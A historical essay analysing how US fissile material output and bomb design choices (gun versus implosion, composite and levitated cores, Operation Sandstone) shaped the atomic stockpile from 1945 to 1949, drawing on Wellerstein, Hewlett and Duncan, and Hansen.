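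The supply of material also determined which bomb Los Alamos tested. By mid-July Oak Ridge had shipped just enough uranium for one gun bomb, so a test would have used up the entire stock. Los Alamos was confident enough in the gun design to use it in war without a test. Implosion was new and needed a trial, and several plutonium bombs were already on the way, as the Department of Energy's *The Trinity Test* explains. The trial used about a month of Hanford's output at that summer's rate, so testing the more efficient design left one fewer bomb for the arsenal.

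Expectations for the test's yield were low. According to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, the test planners prepared for 100 to 10,000 tons, with safety measures for up to 20,000, and on 10 July they put the most probable figure at 4,000. Scientists with no direct part in the test ran a betting pool, and most chose low numbers. Oppenheimer reputedly picked 200 tons. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, Kistiakowsky trusted his explosives but not the physicists' yield calculations and guessed about 1,000 tons, and the physicists were eager to bet against him. Teller guessed about 45,000. The physicist Isidor Rabi won with 18,000, which he chose only because others had already taken all the low numbers.

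The bomb exploded at 5.30 on the morning of 16 July. Fermi dropped slips of paper as the blast wave passed and estimated 10,000 tons from how far they moved. In *The Test*, his report to Stimson, Groves called the result "successful beyond the most optimistic expectations of anyone" and gave 15,000 to 20,000 tons as a conservative estimate. Scientists eventually settled on 21,000 tons, about four times what most people at Los Alamos had predicted. In 2021 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory used new methods to analyse glass formed from melted sand at the site and raised the estimate to 24,800 tons, give or take 2,000.

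The expected yield per kilogram had risen fivefold in six days without any change to the design, so most of the rise was a correction to a forecast, like the revisions to the critical mass. The low forecasts had also allowed for the risk that the implosion would go badly, and one success could not show how often it would go well. The Nagasaki bomb provided further evidence three weeks later, when the same design produced about the same yield. Trinity still mattered greatly to planners, because they could now count on each kilogram of plutonium for several times the energy promised in April.

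### Comparing Hiroshima and Nagasaki

The Hiroshima bomb, with 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, and the Nagasaki bomb, with 6.2 kilograms of plutonium, with the force of about 21,000 tons. The table compares the two bombs. Its last two rows use cost estimates from the early postwar years, when plutonium cost four to eight times as much per gram as uranium-235.

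| Measure | Hiroshima | Nagasaki | Nagasaki divided by Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs per 100 kg of material | 1.6 | 16 | 10 |
| Yield per kg of material (tons of TNT) | 234 | 3,390 | 14.5 |
| Yield per kg, counting only the uranium-235 at Hiroshima | 293 | 3,390 | 11.6 |
| Bombs per dollar of material | – | – | 1.3–2.6 |
| Yield per dollar of material | – | – | 1.8–3.6 |

The tenfold difference matters to a planner who is counting weapons, and the 14.5-fold difference to one who wants the most explosive energy. The second figure is larger because each Nagasaki-type bomb was also more powerful. Much of the advantage in yield per kilogram was unexpected. On 10 July, the planners expected a yield that would have given the Nagasaki design less than three times the Hiroshima bomb's yield per kilogram. The tenfold advantage in numbers did not depend on Trinity's yield, provided that the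 bomb worked.

Only about 80% of the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb was uranium-235, because Oak Ridge's enrichment was incomplete. Counting only the uranium-235 reduces the ratio to 11.6, which is the fairer figure for how well each bomb used its fissile isotope.

Chuck Hansen, a historian of American nuclear weapons, rates the Nagasaki type as 17.5 times as efficient, rather than 14.5. He may have assumed a lower yield for Hiroshima, where no instruments on the ground measured the explosion. Estimates of that yield range from 13,000 to 16,000 tons, and the ratio per kilogram of material falls from about 17 at the low end to 13.5 at the high end. The difference between 14.5 and 17.5 is therefore weak evidence about the designs themselves.

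Plutonium's higher cost per gram offset most of the apparent gain in efficiency that it made possible. Uranium-235 cost around $26 a gram in the early postwar years, so the uranium in a Hiroshima-type bomb cost about $1.7 million. The plutonium in a Nagasaki-type bomb cost between $0.6 million and $1.3 million. A dollar spent on plutonium therefore bought 1.8 to 3.6 times as much yield as a dollar spent on uranium, or about 1.4 to 2.9 times as much if the uranium price applied only to the uranium-235 in the metal.

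The wartime accounts give very different figures from the postwar prices. Dividing the total cost of each site by its output through the end of 1945 gives about $3,800 a gram for plutonium and $4,600 for enriched uranium, making plutonium cheaper. But these averages, like the average cost per bomb, include all the construction costs, so the postwar prices are a better guide to which material to buy next.

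The difference shrinks further when the bombs are compared by the uranium ore they required. A ton of ore could supply about eight times as much uranium-235 as plutonium, but the Hiroshima bomb also contained about eight times as much uranium-235 as the Nagasaki bomb did plutonium, so a ton of ore supplied roughly the same number of bombs by either route. Groves was concerned about ore, and told Stimson about agreements to secure it from the Belgian Congo so that the United States would not exhaust North America's deposits. In 1945, however, the capacity of the plants was the immediate limit on bomb production. A country limited mainly by ore would have benefited much less from the plutonium bomb.

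None of these ratios is a true design multiplier. Plutonium fissions faster than uranium-235 and makes better use of the neutrons it releases, so it would have had some of the Nagasaki bomb's advantage under any workable design. Separating the effects of method and material would require testing both the gun and implosion on the same material. That was impossible with plutonium, which did not work in the gun, but possible in principle with uranium. Groves already expected in April 1945 that implosion, once perfected, would probably be the better method for uranium too. But nobody had yet tested a uranium implosion bomb, and Oak Ridge's entire stock had gone into the gun.

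## The decision not to change the bomb design in July 1945

In the two weeks after the Trinity test, General Groves could have changed the implosion bomb to get more weapons from the same supply of material. The new version would have combined Hanford's plutonium with Oak Ridge's enriched uranium, so that each bomb would need less plutonium. On 24 July he called the change "thoroughly sound", but on 30 July he advised General Marshall to leave the design alone until they had seen what the first bombs did.

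### The material available in July

The United States kept its wartime production figures secret for decades because anyone who had them could estimate how many bombs it could build. Wellerstein pieced them together from two top-secret appendices to the Manhattan District History, Groves's official history of the project. The uranium appendix came out on microfilm in 1977. Its graph of Oak Ridge's shipments to Los Alamos counts only uranium-235 and shows a little over 50 kilograms by the date of the Hiroshima attack, apparently too little for a bomb containing 64 kilograms of uranium. Wellerstein resolved the discrepancy by using the enrichment level on each date to calculate the total weight of uranium shipped.

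The plutonium figures were harder to work out. When the government released part of that appendix in 2014, it blanked out the graph, but Wellerstein found two copies in a database of Hanford documents, where the graph had been public since 1991. The better copy is a poor microfilm scan of two curves with no readable labels. He inferred the scale from similar graphs in the same file, measured the height of the curves in pixels, and concluded that one of them showed the kilograms of plutonium that Hanford had separated.

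One pixel on that graph represents about 1.2 kilograms. A month's output is the difference between two readings, so if each reading is off by one pixel, the monthly figure could be wrong by up to 2.4 kilograms, more than a third of the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb. Wellerstein checked his readings against a separate record of Hanford's shipments in the first four months of 1947. Three of the months agree to within a kilogram, and the fourth differs by 2.4 kilograms. The running totals are more reliable than the monthly figures because an error of a kilogram or two matters less in a larger number.

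He estimated how much plutonium had reached Los Alamos from a clearer graph that the Centers for Disease Control published in 2010. His reading for 29 August 1945 is 27.6 kilograms, and a Los Alamos inventory of that date lists 27.5. The Hanford curve runs about ten days ahead of this one. He thinks the most likely reason is the time it took to pack the plutonium and truck it to New Mexico.

Oak Ridge had shipped 64.3 kilograms of enriched uranium by 17 July, just enough for the Hiroshima bomb, and Wellerstein estimates that a second gun-type bomb would not have been possible until mid-September. A straight line between his figures for 9 September and 2 December suggests the end of September. Either date roughly fits the sixty-day interval that Groves had forecast in April. In *The Third Shot and Beyond (1945)*, Wellerstein (2012) had expected one gun-type bomb a year, because the only output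 figure he had was older and much lower.

Los Alamos had received 18.7 kilograms of plutonium by 1 August, almost exactly enough for three implosion bombs, including the one exploded at Trinity and the one about to be dropped on Nagasaki. According to History News Network's *Was there a Third A-Bomb?*, Tinian, the Pacific island where crews assembled the bombs, already had enough other parts for fifty bombs in late June, though some of these were for practice drops.

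### Oppenheimer's proposal

After Trinity, Oppenheimer suggested using the uranium meant for the Hiroshima bomb to make several implosion bombs. Groves refused because the conversion would take too long. Wellerstein (2012) gives this account in *The Hiroshima Phone Call (1945)*, in answer to a reader's question, and he repeated it to another reader three weeks later. He cites no document in either place, so the exact terms of the proposal are uncertain.

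A message from Groves at about the same time supports the same conclusion. Wellerstein (2020), in *Did the U.S. plan to drop more than two atomic bombs on Japan?*, reports that just after Trinity, Groves told Oppenheimer to expect a third bombing, "in accordance with our original plans", and perhaps a fourth. Wellerstein does not present this message as the reply to the proposal, but it could plausibly be one.

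Oppenheimer's plan would have yielded far more weapons per kilogram of fissile material than the gun design. But the gun-type bomb was almost ready, and some of its components had left for Tinian on 16 July, the day of the Trinity test. Groves expected the first combat implosion bomb to be ready around 6 August and the next on 24 August. Giving up the gun bomb would have left him with one weapon instead of two for most of August, in exchange for several more later.

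He would also have been replacing the original design with one that nobody had tried. The staff regarded the original's success as "a mathematical certainty", according to Alan Carr, a historian at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Trinity was good evidence that implosion would work with uranium too, but not proof.

### Two routes to seven bombs a month

The expected rate for the autumn was already three bombs a month before anyone proposed a new design. In January 1945 Oppenheimer had forecast two or three implosion bombs for September and three for October. On 23 July the War Department telegraphed Stimson, who was with President Truman at the Potsdam Conference, that it hoped for "seven or more in December". It added that any rate above three a month "entails changes in design". Groves was to discuss the changes with Oppenheimer in Chicago the next day.

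On 24 July, Groves (1945) wrote in *Plan of Operations* that reaching seven bombs in December depended on modifying the implosion bomb, which used only plutonium, to use "a combination of plutonium and uranium 235". He foresaw no difficulty in producing the modified bomb.

Six days later Groves (1945), in *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, again forecast seven bombs for December but expected to reach that number without the combined design. Los Alamos would make some implosion bombs from plutonium and others from uranium. The first uranium bombs, in September, would be about two thirds as effective as the Trinity type, and later ones would match it by some time in November.

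| Date of forecast | August | September | October | November | December | New design assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 January | 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 | – | – | None |
| 24 July | 3 | about 3 | – | – | possibly 7 | Both materials in one bomb |
| 30 July | 3 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | at least 5 | 7 | Separate uranium implosion bomb |

Groves did not explain why he changed the basis of the forecast. He may have learned in Chicago that a uranium implosion bomb could be ready sooner than he had thought, but no document confirms this. Both versions of the forecast relied on using Oak Ridge's uranium in implosion bombs instead of the gun-type bomb, which accounted for most of the increase.

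Wellerstein's figures allow a rough estimate of the increase. If the United States had built only the two types it used in 1945, the material it produced in November would have made about four bombs, and December's about 3.4. Groves forecast seven, about twice as many, which implies a design multiplier of roughly two by number of weapons. This compares a wartime forecast with peacetime production, and the plants might have produced more if the war had continued. No one built those seven bombs, so the multiplier measures only what Groves expected from the new designs.

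The uranium bomb's lower power would have reduced this gain only slightly. If Groves meant explosive energy by "effectiveness," the bomb would have had two thirds of Trinity's yield, or about 14,000 tons of TNT. It would then have released about as much energy as the gun-type bomb dropped on Hiroshima while using less uranium.

With a separate uranium bomb in the plan, Groves now expected the combined design to increase the number of bombs only "slightly" by mid-October. The expected gain was smaller than on 24 July because he was now comparing the design with a plan that reached seven bombs a month in December, instead of about three. Wellerstein writes that combining the materials would have improved the production rate "dramatically", which is consistent with Groves's "slightly" if Wellerstein is comparing it with bombs that used only plutonium.

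### The price of a new design

Groves wrote to Marshall on 30 July that switching to the combined design would set production back by ten days at first, and that the project would catch up in about a month. If they decided before 1 August, only two days away, there would probably be no delay.

At three bombs a month, the forecast ten-day setback would have made only about one bomb late. Groves's stated objection was to "the ever present possibilities of difficulties in new designs", and after the delays to implosion that spring he had good reason to doubt the forecast. Even the current design had first been tested only two weeks earlier.

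The objection applied to the uranium implosion bomb as well, but Groves had scheduled that bomb for September. A likely reason he treated the two designs differently is that a fault in the uranium bomb would have affected only the uranium bombs, and production of the plutonium bombs would have continued. If he had moved all production to the combined design, one fault could have stopped all of it. His choice seems more careful than timid, because the separate bombs gave him most of the extra weapons and kept the proven design in production.

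Testing a new design would have reduced the risk but used up scarce material. In April, Groves had allowed for a second test by 1 August if the first went badly (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). He mentions no test of either new design in the declassified text of his July memoranda. Without a test, a new design would have been tried for the first time over Japan. Wellerstein writes that Los Alamos had calculated a fairly high chance of failure even for the existing designs, and points out that three successes are a very small sample.

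Keeping the old design and making more plutonium also carried some risk. Groves warned Marshall that as Hanford raised its rate of production, the plutonium would contain more of an "undesirable isotope", and bombs of the type tested at Trinity might go off too early. This could reduce the energy released by each bomb, though Groves still expected explosions equal to thousands of tons of TNT. It was a milder form of the problem that had ended work on the plutonium gun.

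Groves gave the "world situation" as his reason for waiting. He was probably thinking more about whether Japan would surrender than about whether the bombs would work, since Trinity had largely settled that question for implosion. After 1 August he could no longer expect to make the change without a delay, but waiting would let him find out whether he needed more bombs before he disrupted production of the current ones.

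Groves's own estimate of how many bombs would be needed supports the decision. He had told Oppenheimer to expect three bombings and perhaps four, and the unchanged schedule provided three bombs in August and a fourth in September. The combined design would have provided a few extra bombs in mid-October, which would have mattered only if the war lasted much longer than he expected or the army found another use for them.

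### August 1945

The army was also considering using the bombs to support an invasion. On 13 August General John Hull, who helped to plan operations in the Pacific, asked Colonel L. E. Seeman, an assistant to Groves, how many bombs were coming. Seeman told him to count on three a month until November and possibly one more, for a total of up to seven by the end of October. Hull wondered whether to drop each one as it arrived or save them and use them close together in support of the invasion. Marshall was considering the same question, and Wellerstein estimates that about a dozen bombs might have been used in that way.

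A dozen was several more than Seeman could promise by the end of October. For an invasion that autumn, even a slight increase by mid-October would have been useful, and Groves's decision to wait would have looked worse. Groves had judged the value of the extra bombs for a campaign to shock Japan into surrender, in which the timing of the next bomb mattered more than the total number. Hull himself thought that the Japanese would decide within ten days whether to surrender, and that the next bomb would come too late to influence them.

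Meanwhile, production of the proven design was ahead of schedule. On 10 August Groves (1945) told Marshall that four days had been saved in manufacturing the next implosion bomb. It would be ready for the first good weather after 17 or 18 August, about a week earlier than planned. Marshall replied that no one was to use it without Truman's express authority.

The next day Groves told Oppenheimer not to send the plutonium core to Tinian. In the same conversation Oppenheimer reported progress on the combined bomb, so Los Alamos had continued developing the design while Groves kept it out of production. Japan announced its surrender on 14 August, two months before Groves had expected the change to provide a few more bombs.

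## Composite and levitated cores, 1946–1948

After Japan surrendered, a ten-day setback in production was no longer a good reason to leave the implosion bomb unchanged. The case for changing it also grew stronger, because the United States was making more fissile material overall but less of the plutonium used in its best bomb. Between the autumn of 1945 and the autumn of 1946, Oak Ridge's monthly output of enriched uranium roughly doubled, while Hanford's output of plutonium fell by almost half.

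### The plutonium shortage

The table gives average monthly output for September to November of each year, based on Wellerstein's estimates. The 1946 uranium figure is the average for the whole year, because output was fairly steady from the spring onward. The last row shows how many bombs of the two types used in 1945 the material could have made.

| | Autumn 1945 | Autumn 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium (kg a month) | 36 | 70 |
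| Plutonium (kg a month) | 18 | 10 |
| Uranium made per kg of plutonium (kg) | 2 | 7 |
| Bombs a month, using the 1945 designs | 3.4 | 2.7 |

The total weight of fissile material rose by almost half, but the number of bombs it could supply fell by more than a fifth. A Nagasaki-type bomb needed about six kilograms of plutonium and a gun-type bomb needed 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, so saving a kilogram of plutonium was worth about ten times as much as saving a kilogram of uranium.

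Plutonium output peaked at about 21 kilograms in November 1945 and was just under 10 in September, October and November 1946. Any of these monthly figures could be wrong by more than two kilograms, but the three-month average should be accurate to within one. Output stayed low in early 1947. Hanford's shipping record lists between 8.6 and 9.6 kilograms for each of the first four months, enough for about one and a half Nagasaki-type bombs a month.

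The cause was the condition of the three reactors at Hanford, which the civilian Atomic Energy Commission had taken over from the Manhattan Project in January 1947. Neutrons made the reactors' graphite blocks swell, which bent the tubes that held the uranium fuel. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), describes fears that workers would soon be unable to push fuel through the tubes. Corrosion was also getting worse, and at least one tube had leaked cooling water into the graphite.

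In March 1946 the Army shut down B, the oldest of its three reactors, to keep it in reserve in case the other two failed. The bombs needed polonium, which is made in reactors and loses half its strength in less than five months. The country could not build up a lasting store of it, so without a working reactor even the finished bombs would eventually have become unusable.

In the summer of 1947 Walter Williams, who managed production for the Commission, estimated that one replacement reactor would take eighteen months and a second two years, if they used the old reactors' water supply. New sites would take at least a year longer. Admiral Parsons, who had run the ordnance work at wartime Los Alamos, inspected Hanford and thought the old reactors would decline gradually and might even run indefinitely. In October the Commission decided to start with one replacement and one completely new reactor,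 and by March 1948 more than ten thousand construction workers were at Hanford.

The limited supply of uranium ore was another reason not to rely on production alone. Nearly all of the ore came from a single mine in the Belgian Congo, whose richest veins were exhausted. In September 1947 Groves, by then on the committee that represented the military to the Commission, said he would like ten times as many weapons. But he warned that making them with the existing plants would waste a great deal of ore. Hanford's wartime chemistry recovered the plutonium from used fuel but left the uranium in waste tanks. Groves suggested keeping weapon requirements to a minimum until better processes were ready.

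### The return of the gun-type bomb

By late 1945 the staff at Los Alamos considered the wasteful gun-type bomb obsolete, but in the spring of 1946 documents began to list it as wanted for the stockpile. Sandia Lab News' *Little Boy postwar history mystery enthralls 75th Speaker Series crowd*, a 2024 report of a talk Wellerstein gave at the Sandia weapons laboratory, attributes this reversal to Hanford's production problems. Later in 1946 the Navy also expressed interest in carrying the bomb on its aircraft carriers.

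The gun-type bomb was no more efficient than before, but it used no plutonium. If planners had no better use for Oak Ridge's uranium, each gun-type bomb added to the stockpile, even though it used the material wastefully. The uranium in each bomb cost about $1.7 million at early postwar prices, and it would be better used in an implosion bomb as soon as Los Alamos had one that could use it.

The early stockpile included parts for a couple of dozen gun-type bombs, but perhaps only ten complete weapons were available by 1950. That number depends on what counts as a complete weapon, and Wellerstein said the records conflict. He concluded that whether the gun-type bomb was obsolete depended on the circumstances.

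### How the new cores worked

By combining enriched uranium with plutonium, a composite core spends a plentiful material to save a scarce one.

A levitated core is separated from the surrounding material by a gap. That material picks up speed as it crosses the gap and hits the core harder, much as a swung hammer drives a nail better than one pressed against it. This compresses the core more, so a larger share of it fissions. Levitation works with either plutonium or uranium, so designers could also levitate a composite core, which contains both.

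### Why the improvements waited

Los Alamos had thought of both ideas before the end of the war. Its theorists were doing calculations for a levitated core by March 1945, and Groves and Oppenheimer were discussing the composite core that July. According to *Operation SANDSTONE*, a short history by Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory left more efficient designs "on the drawing boards" because it preferred simpler ones. That choice was sensible when having a few working bombs as soon as possible mattered more than increasing the yield per kilogram of fissile material.

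The composite core became available in 1946, after a delay of only about a year, and the shortage gave the government good reason to adopt it quickly. Chuck Hansen counts 50 cores in the stockpile in January 1948, of which 36 were composite, nine were plutonium alone, and five were both composite and levitated. More than four fifths of the stockpile therefore used a combination of materials that no one had yet tried in a nuclear explosion.

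Groves had refused to take that risk in July 1945, when a hidden fault would have been discovered in a bomb dropped on Japan. In peacetime, the laboratory could hope to find and fix a fault before the bombs were needed. The shortage was another reason to abandon the older design, since each all-plutonium core used material that could have helped make more bombs. The stockpile still depended heavily on an untested design, which might have been used in combat before it was tested if war had broken out in 1947.

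The levitated core was delayed longer. Planners considered it for Operation Crossroads, a pair of nuclear tests against warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in the summer of 1946, but chose the existing plutonium core. Crossroads was meant to measure damage to ships, and a bomb of known strength was probably better suited to that. The two explosions used about 12 kilograms of plutonium, nearly a month's output at the time, and did not improve bomb design.

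Los Alamos was also short of people. Most of its well-known scientists had left in 1945, and those who remained worked in decaying temporary buildings. In February 1947 Oppenheimer, who now chaired the Commission's scientific advisory committee, understood from reports that there had been "no real exploration of new weapons" in the previous seventeen months. Some committee members doubted that Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as director, had the stature for the job. Bradbury later said of the wartime designs that "we had, to put it bluntly, lousy bombs".

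Production competed with research for the staff who remained. Groves had planned to move the manufacture of uranium and plutonium parts to Oak Ridge and Hanford, but Los Alamos had to do the work until those sites had suitable buildings. Hewlett and Duncan report that in the summer of 1947 the laboratory's chemists and metallurgists set aside most of their plans for improving the processes to supply material for the stockpile and the coming tests. The shortage of plutonium made better designs more valuable, but building up the stockpile took time from the people who could have developed them.

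### What halving the plutonium would have gained

By the end of 1946 Oak Ridge had shipped 1,096 kilograms of enriched uranium and Hanford had made about 269 kilograms of plutonium. Without subtracting the material already used in tests and attacks, the uranium was enough for about 17 gun-type bombs and the plutonium for about 43 Nagasaki-type bombs, or 60 in all. That total is the baseline for estimating how many bombs a plutonium-saving design could add.

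If a new design needed half as much plutonium per core and made up the difference with uranium, the same plutonium would supply about 87 bombs instead of 60. That is a gain of 43% (calculated from unrounded totals), or a design multiplier of 1.43 by number of weapons. Subtracting the material used in the first five explosions, at Trinity, Hiroshima, Nagasaki and Bikini, lowers both totals by about a tenth or slightly less, but the gain is still 42%.

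The calculation assumes that there would be enough uranium for all 87 cores. This is reasonable because Wellerstein compared several possible mixtures and found so much more uranium than plutonium that uranium would have run short only if each core had needed a lot of it and very little plutonium.

The gain also depends on what would otherwise have happened to the uranium. Halving the plutonium in each bomb doubles the number of implosion bombs, from 43 to 87. The overall gain is only 43% because the comparison assumes that the government would have used all the remaining uranium to build 17 gun-type bombs. It actually built far fewer. If most of the uranium would otherwise have stayed in storage, the gain would have been closer to 100% than to 43%. The government could also have made gun-type bombs from any uranium left over from the new cores.

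The same design would add much less to a month's output in the autumn of 1946 than to the total stock, raising the number of bombs from about 2.7 to 3.1 a month, an increase of only 18%. Plutonium output was so low that stretching it further could add only a few bombs and would leave most of the uranium unused. A more efficient way to use uranium on its own offered a larger gain. Hewlett and Duncan write that until Los Alamos found one, Hanford would remain the main source of material for weapons.

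Los Alamos had been working on this since 1945. Groves had expected uranium implosion bombs to be ready that September, but two and a half years later the laboratory still had not tested one.

Besides fissile material, a shortage of other weapon parts limited the stockpile. The United States apparently had only 13 nuclear weapons in June 1947, far fewer than its plutonium alone could have supplied. A finished weapon also needed explosives, electronics and precision parts, which the laboratory had made in small numbers during the war, largely by trial and error. Bradbury described the weapons in the stockpile as closer to laboratory devices than to production models. A better core could not help much while these other parts were missing. But by January 1948 there were 50 cores, and by the middle of that year about 50 weapons, so the shortage of other parts seems to have largely ended.

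Very few people knew how small the stockpile was. In February 1947 the members of the Commission's advisory committee received the figures only orally, with their notebooks closed, and only to within 20%.

### Operation Sandstone

President Truman approved the next series of tests, Operation Sandstone, on 27 June 1947. *Operation Sandstone* (Berkhouse, Davis and colleagues, 1983), the official report on participants' radiation exposure, explains that the series, unlike Crossroads, was mainly meant to prove new weapon designs, which nobody had done since Trinity. Measuring the effects on equipment and buildings was secondary. The designers wanted to test levitated and composite cores and find out which designs used fissile material most efficiently. Military planners estimated that a war with the Soviet Union could require as many as 200 weapons, four times the number available even in mid-1948.

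The tests took place at Enewetak, a remote atoll in the Marshall Islands. At its peak the operation involved 10,366 people from the Department of Defense, 9,890 of them in uniform. Planners expected the Commission and the armed forces to share a cost of about $20 million, around a twentieth of what the Manhattan Project had spent on Hanford. At early postwar prices, the same sum would have paid for the plutonium in 15 to 31 Nagasaki-type bombs, but Hanford's failing reactors could not have produced that plutonium any sooner, even with more money.

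The tests also harmed the islanders and some of the workers. The Navy moved the atoll's roughly 140 inhabitants to Ujelang, an uninhabited atoll more than 120 miles away. According to Berkhouse and colleagues, eleven people received more radiation than the operation's limit, although the average dose was low. After the last test, three men removing radioactive filters from aircraft burned their hands badly enough to need skin grafts.

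Testing also used up cores. The task force took six to the Pacific, but the Commission allowed it to explode only three, about 6% of the national stockpile. The tests could show whether the rest of the stockpile, and everything Hanford and Oak Ridge made afterwards, should go into a different kind of core. If a new design increased the number of bombs from future material by even a tenth, it would make up for the three cores once the plants had produced enough material for 30 bombs of the old design.

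The timing made the sacrifice harder. On 31 March 1948 Soviet authorities ordered inspections of American, British and French military trains travelling to Berlin. The next day General Kenneth Nichols, Groves's wartime deputy, told the Commission that the situation might lead to war. They spent a few minutes discussing whether to postpone Sandstone to save what remained of the stockpile. Nichols was inclined to go ahead with the first test but thought the Commission might have to cancel the second and third if the crisis worsened.

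Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, was more worried about the weapon assembly teams than about the cores. The teams were due to go to Enewetak, and he feared that a surprise attack on the ships there could leave the United States unable to assemble the weapons it had stored as parts at home. His fears proved groundless.

### The three tests

All three tests used levitated cores. The dates are local.

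| Test | Date in 1948 | Material | Yield (tons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Ray | 15 April | Plutonium and uranium | 37,000 |
| Yoke | 1 May | Uranium | 49,000 |
| Zebra | 15 May | Uranium | 18,000 |

X-Ray, the first nuclear explosion of a composite core, released about 1.8 times as much energy as the Nagasaki bomb and used its material somewhat more efficiently than Los Alamos had predicted. The result was reassuring about the 36 older, solid composite cores in the stockpile, but it did not test them directly because X-Ray's core was levitated. It also can't show how much of the improvement came from levitation and how much from the mixture of materials.

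Yoke was the largest explosion anyone had yet produced, but it had a reputation for wasting fissile material. It released more energy than X-Ray or Zebra because it used more material, and it got less from each kilogram. A country with a limited supply of uranium would get fewer weapons and less total yield from bombs like Yoke than from a more efficient design. Larger explosions also tend to cause less destruction per unit of energy, as Smyth had noted in 1945. Yoke would have been the better choice only against a target that needed one very large explosion.

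Zebra had the smallest yield of the three tests but was the most useful. It released slightly less energy than the Nagasaki bomb but used no plutonium, and it was more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb while using far less uranium. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, called it the hardest and most important of the three. Its design soon went into production for the Mark 4, the first nuclear bomb that the United States intended to mass-produce.

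Zebra also allowed a comparison that had been missing in 1945, between the gun and implosion using the same material. The Hiroshima bomb and Zebra both used enriched uranium, so the large saving between them came mostly from better design, chiefly the switch from the gun to implosion. Levitation added to the saving, but these two explosions alone do not show by how much. Some of the difference may also reflect Oak Ridge's improved product, which contained 95% uranium-235 by the end of 1946, compared with about 80% in the Hiroshima bomb.

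After this result, planners no longer had to put Oak Ridge's uranium into wasteful gun-type bombs or hold it until Hanford supplied plutonium. Each plant could supply implosion bombs independently, or the two could combine their material in composite cores. Plutonium was still valuable, but a month of poor output at Hanford would no longer hold back the whole programme.

Since the war, officials had considered moving the Los Alamos laboratory or even closing it. According to *Operation SANDSTONE*, the tests also secured the laboratory's place as the country's designer of nuclear weapons.

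### The end of the old cores

In May 1948, before the third test, Bradbury ordered an immediate halt to production of the old cores. All new fissile material would go into the new models, and the laboratory would give priority to parts for the Mark 4, even if that delayed weapons it was already making for the stockpile. Hewlett and Duncan write that the first two tests had already verified the new design. However, the core that the Mark 4 would use had not yet been tested, and would be only in the third test, Zebra.

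He was accepting the kind of interruption that Groves had avoided in July 1945. A delay was now less harmful, despite the crisis over Berlin, because the country was not at war and already had about 50 weapons. Continuing was also more wasteful, because any plutonium put into a core of the old design would stay in an inefficient weapon until someone remade the core.

On 26 May Bradbury told visiting commissioners and officers that Sandstone had made virtually every component of the existing weapons obsolete. Los Alamos could not just send out replacement parts, he said, because many weapons would have to go back whole to Sandia for modification. The new designs could therefore immediately increase the number of bombs made from new material, but they would improve the existing stockpile only as fast as workers could rebuild it.

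The supply of new plutonium was also about to grow. By March 1948 the Commission's general manager had concluded that the two working reactors at Hanford were unlikely to fail suddenly and should last at least three more years. The Commission therefore no longer needed to hold B in reserve, and it authorised its restart in April, the month of the first Sandstone test. All three reactors were running by the summer, so plutonium production and bomb design were both improving as the stockpile began to grow quickly.

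## How much of the stockpile's growth came from design, 1948–1951

The United States had 56 atomic bombs in June 1948 and 169 a year later, by Chuck Hansen's count. The efficient cores proved at Sandstone certainly contributed to this growth, and a rough estimate based on the material on hand suggests that they account for between a fifth and about 70% of it. Later accounts often credit the tripling to these cores.

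Growth in weapons equals growth in material times the design multiplier, so a factor of 3.0 could come entirely from material, entirely from design, or from a combination of the two. This relationship is exact only if all the material is in finished weapons, and in 1948 some of it was not.

### Estimates of Sandstone's effect

Secondary accounts usually put the gain at 75%, but they differ on what increased. In some, levitation raised the yield from a given quantity of fissile material by 75%, while in others the new cores raised the stockpile's total yield by 75%. These claims are equivalent only if the Commission remade all its old cores.

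Hewlett and Duncan saw the Commission's secret files, but classification rules kept the specific numbers out of their account of weapon requirements. Their chapter on Sandstone gives no percentage gain for either yield or number of weapons. The closest it comes is a letter to Truman, drafted in January 1949, in which the Commission explained that it was converting production to the new models and could now make more weapons than the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for in late 1947. This was a gain in number, but its size is unknown.

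According to another official account, Sandstone enabled the Commission to double its small stockpile. The table shows, for each possible design multiplier, how much of the tripling would have come from new material and other causes.

| Design multiplier by number | Growth left to explain |
|---|---|
| 1 (no gain) | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.75 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.5 |

The third row uses the 75% as an increase in the number of weapons, which no source supports. *Operation SANDSTONE*, the short Los Alamos history, lists the larger number of weapons and the larger yield of each device as separate results of the tests.

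### Why yield cannot stand in for number

If a new core holds as much fissile material as the old one and releases 75% more energy, each bomb is stronger, but the country can't build more of them. To use the efficiency gain to build more bombs, designers must put less material into each core.

They could shrink the cores until each new bomb was only as powerful as an old one, but the number of bombs would probably rise by less than 75%, because smaller bombs tend to release less energy per kilogram, as Smyth had noted. The number could rise by more than 75% if the armed forces would accept weaker bombs. Zebra, the test whose design went into production, had a slightly lower yield than the Nagasaki bomb.

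The Commission could therefore choose how to use the better designs. The Mark 4 eventually came in versions with yields from 1,000 to 31,000 tons of TNT, depending partly on the core. We can't work out from total yield alone how many bombs of each strength the Commission made, or how much material it used in them.

### How much the material grew

An independent estimate of the growth in material narrows the range for design's share. Wellerstein's production estimates run to the end of 1946, and Hanford's shipping record adds the first four months of 1947. The estimate below assumes that plutonium output stayed at nine kilograms a month until June 1948, then rose by half because a third reactor had joined the other two. It also assumes that enriched uranium output stayed at 70 kilograms a month throughout. The plutonium and uranium totals both exclude the material used in the five explosions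 before Sandstone.

| | June 1948 | June 1949 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (kg) | about 410 | about 570 | 1.4 |
| Enriched uranium (kg) | about 2,290 | about 3,130 | 1.4 |
| Bombs | 56 | 169 | 3.0 |

The assumption of fairly steady output fits the official plans. In April 1948 Truman approved a plan to keep production at roughly the level authorised for 1947, which in practice let the Commission make all it could with its existing plants. The main addition was the restarted B reactor. None of the new plants could have contributed much by June 1949. Of Hanford's new reactors, H was due that summer and another still lacked a water supply. An addition to the Oak Ridge enrichment plant would not start production until mid-1951.

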